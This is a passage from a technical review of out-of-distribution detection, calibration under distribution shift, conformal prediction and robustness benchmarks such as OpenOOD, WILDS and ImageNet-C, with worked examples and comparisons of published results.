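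A perfect score can be misleading. Eight of the nine methods scored 100% at detecting digits with inverted stripes, but one of those eight, the deep one-class method, was responding strongly to vertical edges. On digits with altered brightness, the same method scored 13.7%, while the other eight scored at least 99%.

### Five names for similar tasks

Yang and colleagues wrote their survey partly because researchers were studying much the same problem under five names. They compare the five tasks by what counts as unfamiliar, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it sees all the data at once.

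| Task | What it should find | Must it classify familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Sensory changes or a new class | No |
| Novelty detection | A new class | No |
| Open-set recognition | A new class | Yes |
| OOD detection | Usually a new class | Usually |
| Outlier detection | Any example unlike the majority of a given collection | No |

Yang and colleagues use handwritten digits as an example. A novelty detector trained on the digits 0 to 5 should distinguish them from the digits 6 to 9. An open-set recogniser should do this and also identify which digit from 0 to 5 an image shows. For out-of-distribution detection, researchers usually take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset instead of holding back some classes, but Yang and colleagues consider the underlying problem the same.

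In the taxonomy, Yang and colleagues assume that either p(x) changes alone, which they call covariate shift, or p(y) and p(x) both change, which they call semantic shift. They write that a change in p(y) naturally triggers one in p(x). But in the spam example of concept shift, the share of spam fell while the distribution of email lengths stayed the same, so the taxonomy does not cover this kind of shift.

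Their formula for semantic shift, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), is also too broad. Their text makes clear that they mean new classes, but the formula also includes label shift, such as a rise in the share of spam from 18% to 50%. A spam filter shouldn't reject the additional spam as unfamiliar.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed a stricter definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. None of the three spam shifts meets this definition, because long and short emails, both spam and legitimate, already occurred in training. A batch of emails with a picture and no text would meet it.

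### Scores from a trained classifier

Most OOD detectors reuse an existing classifier. For each class k, a neural network produces a number zₖ called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The original baseline for OOD detection is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of these. If it is below a threshold, the detector flags the input. The energy score uses the logits differently:

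E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Low energy counts as familiar. The two scores can disagree, as they do for these two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5.02 | −5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 10.02 | −10.02 |

Every logit in the second row is 5 higher than in the first. This multiplies each exponential by e⁵, which cancels in the softmax but adds 5 to the log-sum-exp. The two inputs therefore have the same MSP, but the second counts as more familiar under the energy score.

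The energy score has some theoretical appeal because an energy-based model assigns each input a density proportional to exp(−E). If the classifier were a good model of this kind, its energies would rank inputs by how common they are. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that. The usual loss is −log of the probability given to the correct label. If the first class is correct, this loss is about 0.025 for both inputs. The loss therefore doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which affects the energy score.

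Other scores use the network's features, typically the values in its second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features h are from the average μ of a class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

d² = (h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains each feature's variance and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 9. An input 3 units from the average along the first feature has d² = 9, but one 3 units away along the second has d² = 1, because the second feature often varies by that much. The detector uses the distance to the closest class.

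The Mahalanobis distance works well if each class forms a single cluster of points. If a class forms two separate clusters, its average lies in the empty space between them, so an input there would get a small distance and appear typical. Nearest-neighbour detection would flag that input because it measures the distance to the closest training examples and doesn't assume a single cluster.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The developer collects foreign examples and adds a second term to the loss,

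loss on familiar examples + α × loss on outliers,

where the target for every outlier is an equal probability for each class. With three classes, the network learns to give outliers probabilities close to one third each, which makes them easy to flag by MSP. Yang and colleagues report that this can greatly improve detection, but that the benefit depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later.

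Estimating p(x) directly can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Both Yang and colleagues and Ruff and colleagues report that deep generative models sometimes assign a higher density to foreign images than to familiar ones. One explanation in Ruff and colleagues' review is that fine detail dominates the density in some of these models.

### Two ways to measure false positives

The standard measure of an OOD detector is the AUROC (also called the AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its classifier's confidence is badly calibrated.

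A deployed detector has to use one threshold, so researchers also report the false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR@95. This measure has two conflicting definitions. OpenOOD treats foreign inputs as the positive class, so FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags as foreign when it catches 95% of foreign ones. Other researchers treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

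The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different results. A detector might give 90% of familiar inputs a score of 1, the other 10% a score of 3, and every foreign input a score of 2, where higher means more unusual. To catch the foreign inputs, it must flag everything that scores 2 or more, including 10% of familiar inputs, so FPR@95 is 10% under OpenOOD's definition. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, it must accept everything that scores 3 or less, including all the foreign inputs, so FPR@95 is 100% under the other definition. The AUROC is 90% in both cases.

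Neither measure reflects how rare foreign inputs are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 inputs, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of familiar inputs will raise 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. They suggest measuring precision among the k most suspicious cases when a team of fraud analysts can check only k a day.

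### OpenOOD and later comparisons

OpenOOD is a shared set of tests and code for comparing OOD detectors. Version 1.5 supports 40 methods and has four standard benchmarks, based on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. Each benchmark tests a classifier on "near" unfamiliar images, which are hard to distinguish from the familiar classes, and on "far" ones, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other objects, while the far ones include digits and textures.

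Zhang and colleagues put much of their work into keeping the tests fair. They removed supposedly foreign images that belonged to familiar classes, including 1,203 from one collection. They also provided separate foreign images for choosing a method's settings. Some earlier researchers had chosen these settings using the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the classes used for outlier exposure had overlapped with those in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

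Their main finding was that no method did best everywhere. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, of some of the methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
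| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

ASH removes weak signals inside the network and rescales the rest. It was the worst of these six methods on CIFAR-10 but the best of the five tested on ImageNet. MSP, the oldest and simplest, was still competitive on near images. Outlier exposure did best on CIFAR-10, but on a 200-class version of ImageNet it was only 1.5 points better than MSP for near images and about a point worse for far ones.

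The gap between near and far images on ImageNet is partly a result of how the datasets were sorted. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for Zhang and colleagues to sort unfamiliar images by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by their difficulty for existing detectors.

OpenOOD also has "full-spectrum" tests, which include images of familiar classes that look different from the training images, such as blurred photographs. A detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog but reject an unknown animal. All current approaches did much worse on these tests than on the standard one, so part of their success on the standard test may come from reacting to how an image looks rather than to what it shows.

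The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used different networks as well as different images, and later studies examined how much the network matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. Average detection performance rose with classification accuracy up to a point and then fell. This qualifies a finding in Yang and colleagues' survey that classifiers that are more accurate on familiar classes also tend to detect new ones better.

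Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on two kinds of network in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. For convolutional networks trained in three ways, energy and the largest logit were often best when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images. Scores based on the positions of features relative to the classes did better when the images were less similar. For vision transformers, the best scores often measured the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions.

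They then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network, using only measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. They produced a shortlist for each network and measured the shortlist's "regret", the gap between the best score on it and the best of all 22. For near images, the shortlist had a regret of 0.93, compared with 2.08 for the strongest single score.

This comparison overstates the method's benefit because it counted only the best of about eight scores in each shortlist. Random shortlists of the same length had a regret of 1.46, so more than half of the improvement came from having eight tries instead of one. The same was true for images at greater distances. A developer with no foreign examples would still have to choose one of the eight. The predictions transferred from one convolutional network to another, but on ImageNet models and vision transformers they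 were about as good as random shortlists.

A detector with a high AUROC may still be unable to identify what is wrong with an input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that scores on CIFAR-10 separated familiar images from several kinds of unfamiliar ones, but that the scores for the unfamiliar kinds overlapped heavily with one another. A user may therefore not be able to tell from the score whether a flagged image has been tampered with or shows something outside the training classes, such as a butterfly.

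### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more basic than the choice of score. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those in training, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

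A classifier may not learn features that don't help to separate its own classes, because training doesn't reward them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it reached 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from a vehicle also fit a dog, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect the dogs as unfamiliar, its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

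To measure how common this problem is, Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and gave a second classifier the features of both familiar and foreign images, along with labels that no real detector has, showing which were which. The second classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, because the second classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have done better.

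They also found that, when the features did contain the necessary information, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the foreign images, and directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

A classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to choose. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about images of striped textures as about familiar objects. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the logit-based scores wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

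Li and colleagues found similar failures in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, which is no better than chance. This example is less convincing because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so a user might well want the model to answer these questions instead of rejecting them.

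They also tested the usual remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes that looked different. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of images made it worse at generalizing.
- **An extra "unknown" class** worked only for foreign inputs like those in training. A network that had learned to tell keyboards and porcupines from "unknown" cups and skyscrapers could recognize bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.
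- **Estimating the model's uncertainty about its own parameters** became less useful with more training data. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but foreign inputs don't cease to exist.
- **Larger networks** helped, but slowly. The largest one they tested still had more than 5% irreducible error on a difficult set of new classes.

Even a perfect density estimate does not guarantee the best detector. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), which resembles the importance weights used for covariate shift. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and foreign inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a variance of 1. Flagging inputs with low familiar density, which are those far from 0 in either direction, gives an AUROC of about 86%, while flagging the largest values gives about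 92%.

But the second rule, flagging the largest numbers, is better only for someone who knows that foreign inputs tend to be larger. If their distribution were centred on −2 instead, this rule would give an AUROC of about 8%, while the density rule would still give 86%. The best detector therefore depends on what the foreign inputs are like, and density may still be a good choice when nobody knows.

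The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that using supervised classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments show that familiar features or high confidence can't guarantee that an input is familiar. But several of the methods they criticise score above 90% on OpenOOD's easier tests, and they acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This requires an assumption about that distribution, just as adapting to a target without labels requires an assumption about how the target relates to the source.

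*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes itself as complementing this critique rather than rebutting it. It found a benchmark whose "foreign" set included a class the model had been trained on, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Some apparent failures of detection are therefore fixable errors in the test. The paper also supports Li and colleagues' experimental finding that a cruder description of how the features vary can improve detection.

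### Which survey to read

Ruff and colleagues' review is the best place to learn the mathematics. It also works through practical examples, such as detecting thyroid disease from six measurements, where the first attempt does poorly because the measurements are on different scales. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers much the same tasks as Yang and colleagues' survey and explains methods with formulas and pictures, for newcomers as well as experienced researchers. Yang and colleagues' survey is more useful for sorting out the terminology. It describes many methods, but mostly in a sentence or two each, and gives no formula for the energy score.

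Newer surveys often discuss detection in a particular setting. Tamang and colleagues cover it alongside methods for adapting to a shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* states that detectors trained on labelled out-of-distribution examples usually outperform others if the training data are complete and accurate. Ruff and colleagues are more cautious, because known anomalies rarely represent everything that could go wrong. Li and colleagues' example of hamsters and mice illustrates this difficulty well.

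*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) starts from Yang and colleagues' five tasks and updates the subject for models that learn from images and text together. One such model, CLIP, can sort images into any classes that a user names. If the user names only cats and dogs, a photograph of an aeroplane counts as unfamiliar, even though CLIP's training data probably contained many aeroplanes. "Familiar" here means belonging to a named class rather than resembling the training data, so it matters what each name covers. In the document collection described earlier, a user who listed "budget" as a class would still need to decide whether it included receipts.

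## Does a model's confidence stay reliable when the data change?

An OOD detector helps a developer decide whether to use a prediction. Alternatively, the developer can keep using the classifier and rely on its probabilities, which should become less extreme as its accuracy falls. For this to work, the model has to be calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and stay calibrated after a shift.

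*Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* (Tran, Lakshminarayanan and Snoek, 2020) is a two-and-a-half-hour NeurIPS tutorial on this subject. Its three parts cover motivation, foundations and recent advances. It suits people who already train neural networks, since the second part soon reaches Gaussian processes, and it has links to code instead of exercises. The same speakers gave a similar lecture at a Berkeley Lab school on deep learning for science, and Lelarge and Bursuc, in *Uncertainty estimation*, define the main terms for their own students in almost the same words.

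One of the tutorial's examples is a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Missing a case has a loss of 10, and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is p, calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of 10p, and calling the patient diseased has an expected loss of 1 − p. The program should therefore report disease whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A miscalibrated model that gave 5% when the true probability was 20% would lead to the wrong decision, even though the patient is more likely to be healthy at either probability.

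### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose the spam filter that looks only at length has learned the training probabilities exactly. It flags long emails with 50% confidence and passes short ones with 90% confidence, so its predictions fall into two confidence bins.

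| | Training | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on long emails (confidence 50%) | 50% | 50% | 10% | 82% |
| Accuracy on short emails (confidence 90%) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 66% | 74% | 72% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

For label shift, the calculation is 0.339 × 0.32 + 0.661 × 0.236 ≈ 0.26.

Covariate shift lowers the filter's accuracy by 16 points, but its average confidence falls by the same amount, so it stays perfectly calibrated. Under concept shift, no method that uses only the emails could correct the confidence. Tran and colleagues list covariate shift, label shift and new classes as examples of dataset shift, but not concept shift.

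A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. In the tutorial's example, three of ten cases are positive and a model gives every case a 30% chance. Its ECE is zero, although it can't tell the cases apart. A second model that gave the three positives 90% and the others 10% would have an ECE of 0.1, because it would always be right but only 90% confident. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), correctly favors the second model. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.01.

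### Noisy data and missing data

The tutorial separates two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise or missing features. If half of long emails are spam, a filter that sees only length can only guess about them, however many it trains on. Model uncertainty arises because many models fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs, and more data reduces it. For example, a filter trained only on text has model uncertainty about emails that contain only a picture.

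Ordinary training produces a single set of parameters, so the network's probabilities can represent data uncertainty but not model uncertainty. The tutorial teaches several ways to improve those probabilities.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits (5, 1, 0) give a top probability of 82% instead of 98%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses T using held-out source data, which corrects overconfidence on that distribution. The slide on this method ends with "Caveat: Dataset shift...".

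**Deep ensembles** train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the probabilities. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 to an email being spam, their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence to 0.65.

**Bayesian neural networks** average over all possible parameters θ, weighted by how probable the training data make them:

p(y|x, data) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|data) dθ.

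Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces p(θ|data) with a simpler distribution, while Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time and averages the results. Tran and colleagues explain that variational methods tend to explore the area around one good solution, whereas the members of an ensemble reach different solutions.

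An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of a single network. Part of the tutorial's section on recent advances covers ways to reduce these requirements. One method, BatchEnsemble, shares a weight matrix between the members and gives each member two vectors that modify it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, each member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

### The 2019 experiment

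The tutorial's claim that calibration gets worse under shift comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). Lakshminarayanan and Snoek co-wrote the paper, and Lakshminarayanan had also helped develop deep ensembles.

They trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities, for a total of 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They also trained networks to predict clicks on online adverts, and simulated shift by replacing some of the adverts' categories at random. The table shows the median ECE across the shifted tests and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the tests exceeded.

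| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

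Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method tested as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling still helped on images, but much less under severe corruption, and it made calibration worse on the advert data. Ensembles were the most reliable on corrupted images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't have the same effect, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come only from their size. Five members gave most of the benefit.

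The paper recommends ensembles overall. On the adverts, they had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but their ECE was no better than an ordinary network's. Variational inference did best on shifted MNIST digits but was hard to get working on larger datasets, so results on digits alone aren't enough for a student to choose a method.

Ovadia and colleagues call the corruptions covariate shift. Covariate shift did not affect the spam filter's calibration because the filter had learned the correct probability for every possible input. The image networks had trained on few images like the corrupted ones, so their training did little to determine what probabilities they would give for those images.

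Even ensembles were overconfident when the data included new classes. In a test with DNA sequences from 10 familiar and 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria, the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

### Newer image models

These results describe networks from 2019, and later ones behave differently. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models. Calibration still worsened under shift, but more slowly for recent families such as vision transformers. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on shifted ones. More pretraining data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration, even when the amount rose from 1.3 million images to 300 million.

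Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some even newer models are underconfident on ordinary images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. As image corruption increased, the newer models' ECE fell.

When a shift in the data improves a model's calibration, the improvement is partly luck. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and corruption lowers both its accuracy and its confidence to 75%. The gap disappears because the shift has cancelled an earlier error. If temperature scaling had first raised the confidence to 90%, the same fall in confidence would leave it at 85%, which is 10 points too high. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of harm in the model EVA, where temperature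 scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption, compared with the unscaled model.

Which models are best calibrated also depends on the kind of image. On four biomedical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model best calibrated on ImageNet will also be best calibrated on its scans.

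### Language models

A language model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or from a number it outputs when prompted to rate its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that word probabilities measure how likely the text is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. It also describes models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers as "systematically overconfident". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 0.3 on mathematics problems before such training, and the training then increased the overconfidence.

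Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trace the problem to the reward. A model that gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one loses nothing by guessing with complete confidence. They subtracted a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.2. In general, the best confidence to state is the true probability p, which gives an average score of p². Because p² increases with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

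A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer them. It was then tested on six other sets of questions. The table gives its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Questions like those in training | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
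| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model was wrong about 37% of the time on familiar questions and 46% on unfamiliar ones. Its expected calibration errors (ECEs) matched these error rates, as they would if it claimed certainty about every answer. The Brier penalty improved calibration on both kinds of question without substantially reducing accuracy, but the ECE was still seven times higher on the unfamiliar sets. *CALIBER* (2026) likewise improved calibration on some new tasks and concluded that calibration outside the training distribution "remains challenging".

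The strongest models are still poorly calibrated on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 academic questions and reports a calibration error based on their stated confidence. When the test launched, accuracies were below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026 the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next two both had accuracies of about 46.5%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%, so one can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy.

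This leaderboard is not a controlled test of shift, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on a test made up of questions it had already gotten wrong. This selection effect matters less for models released later.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels in place of a single label with a probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, such as 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, teach the method with short programs that readers can run. With 99 labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, it works as follows:

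1. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label.
2. Find the 90th smallest score, q.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at most q.

If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. For n examples and an error rate of α, q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, and

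P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce large, uninformative sets.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose a filter's sets contain the correct label for 95% of short emails and 70% of long ones. If 20% of emails are long, coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 90%. If covariate shift raises the share of long emails to 60%, coverage falls to 80%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

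*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee with importance weights. In this example, long emails get a weight of 3 and short ones 0.5, so the weighted coverage on the old examples is 80%, which correctly predicts the shortfall on the new data. The method then raises q until the weighted coverage reaches 90%.

The method also counts the new input's own weight, as if its score were infinite. If only one of 100 old emails was long, that email has a weight of 60 and the other 99 have a total weight of 40. A new long email would then make up 60/160, or 37.5%, of the total. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the set has to include both "spam" and "legitimate", which preserves the guarantee but doesn't help classify the email.

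Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Weighting also made coverage vary more between repetitions, because it reduces the effective sample size. The test was favourable because they created the shift themselves and each input had only five features, which made the weights easier to estimate.

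Angelopoulos and Bates also cover gradual drift, where one can give recent examples more weight. If εᵢ measures how far the distribution behind example i is from the current one, and the normalized weights are wᵢ, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ.

If every εᵢ is 0.05, a 90% target still guarantees at least 80%. But nobody knows the εᵢ exactly in advance, so a developer has to guess how fast the data are changing.

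### Confidence based on the wrong feature

A model can have low uncertainty while relying on the wrong features. Suppose every spam email in the training data mentions a prize and comes from one internet domain, while no legitimate email does either. One filter could rely on the prize and another on the domain. They would give identical probabilities for all emails that follow this pattern, and so have the same ECE, Brier score and prediction sets. If the spammers moved to a new domain, the second filter would confidently let their emails through.

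An ensemble would become less confident only if some of its members relied on the prize and others on the domain. Ten networks with the same design and training data may all learn whichever feature is easier, and then agree on the wrong answer. To find out which feature a filter uses, a developer would need emails that contain only one of the two, such as a prize offer from another domain.

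## What do students learn from benchmarks of distribution shift?

A benchmark of distribution shift is a shared set of training and test data that differ in a known way, such as photographs from different cameras. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, and courses use them to show students how much a shift can reduce accuracy. A benchmark might also reveal that a spam filter relies on the sender's address instead of the prize offer, but only if the test data include messages in which just one of the two indicates spam.

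### Benchmarks in two courses

Gokhale's *CMSC 491/691* is a course on robust machine learning at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, for undergraduates and graduate students. After an introduction, its topics are:

1. Domain adaptation
2. Domain generalization
3. OOD detection
4. Adversarial and backdoor attacks
5. Uncertainty and calibration
6. Continual learning
7. Self-supervised learning
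8. Adaptation at test time
9. Unlearning and model editing
10. Interpretability
11. Logic and common sense
12. Trade-offs between kinds of robustness
13. An invited talk

Most topics come with three or four research papers. The three for domain adaptation all describe adversarial feature matching. The readings for the next two topics each end with a benchmark, DomainBed for domain generalization and OpenOOD for detection.

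Students see benchmarks before they reach the theory. Gokhale's slides on domain adaptation measure performance by the "fraction of mistakes during testing", explain that shift makes models fail, and then present the DomainBed and WILDS benchmarks. At the University of Pennsylvania, Wong's lecture introduces shift with a comment moderation model, qualifies the model's 92.2% average accuracy with a "but…", and then goes through all ten WILDS datasets.

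### WILDS and the satellite images

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology to choose shifts that occur in practice. They call a group of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital, a domain. If P_d is the distribution for domain d and q_d is its share of the data, the whole distribution is

P = Σ q_d P_d.

In these benchmarks, the share of data from each domain differs between training and testing. In domain generalization, the test domains don't occur in the training data. In subpopulation shift, they all do, but in different proportions, and models are usually scored by their accuracy on the domain where they do worst.

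One dataset combines the two. Models sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. They train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images of the same regions from 2016 onwards. In one example, a model was right about 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, which supplied far fewer training images. If 90% of the test images had come from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the overall accuracy would have been 53%, which would have hidden the low accuracy on African images.

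African images might simply be harder to classify. To check for explanations like this, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with later images from the test distribution. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on average, so much of the failure came from the training data.

The next table gives results for this dataset and three others. Plain training, or empirical risk minimization, minimizes only the average loss on the training data. The last column gives the best result from three specialized methods.

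| Task | Test | Plain training, no shift | Plain training, shift | Best specialized method, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Classify satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

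The specialized methods clearly helped only with detecting toxic comments. The best one for that task gave more weight to whichever group had the highest loss, but balancing the classes worked about as well.

Students can't learn from WILDS how often distribution shift is harmful, because Koh and colleagues chose its ten datasets only from those where shift substantially reduced performance. They left out several others, including a driving dataset with changes of place and time, because accuracy hardly fell.

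### ImageNet-C and its relatives

Other benchmarks create the shift artificially. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital noise, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The resulting 75 corrupted versions make up ImageNet-C. They made a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, in the same way. A related benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of slightly changing images to measure how often a network's prediction changes.

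Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of an older network, AlexNet. For corruption c, with E_s,c as the error rate at severity s,

CE_c = Σ E_s,c (network) / Σ E_s,c (AlexNet),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error averages this over the 15 corruptions.

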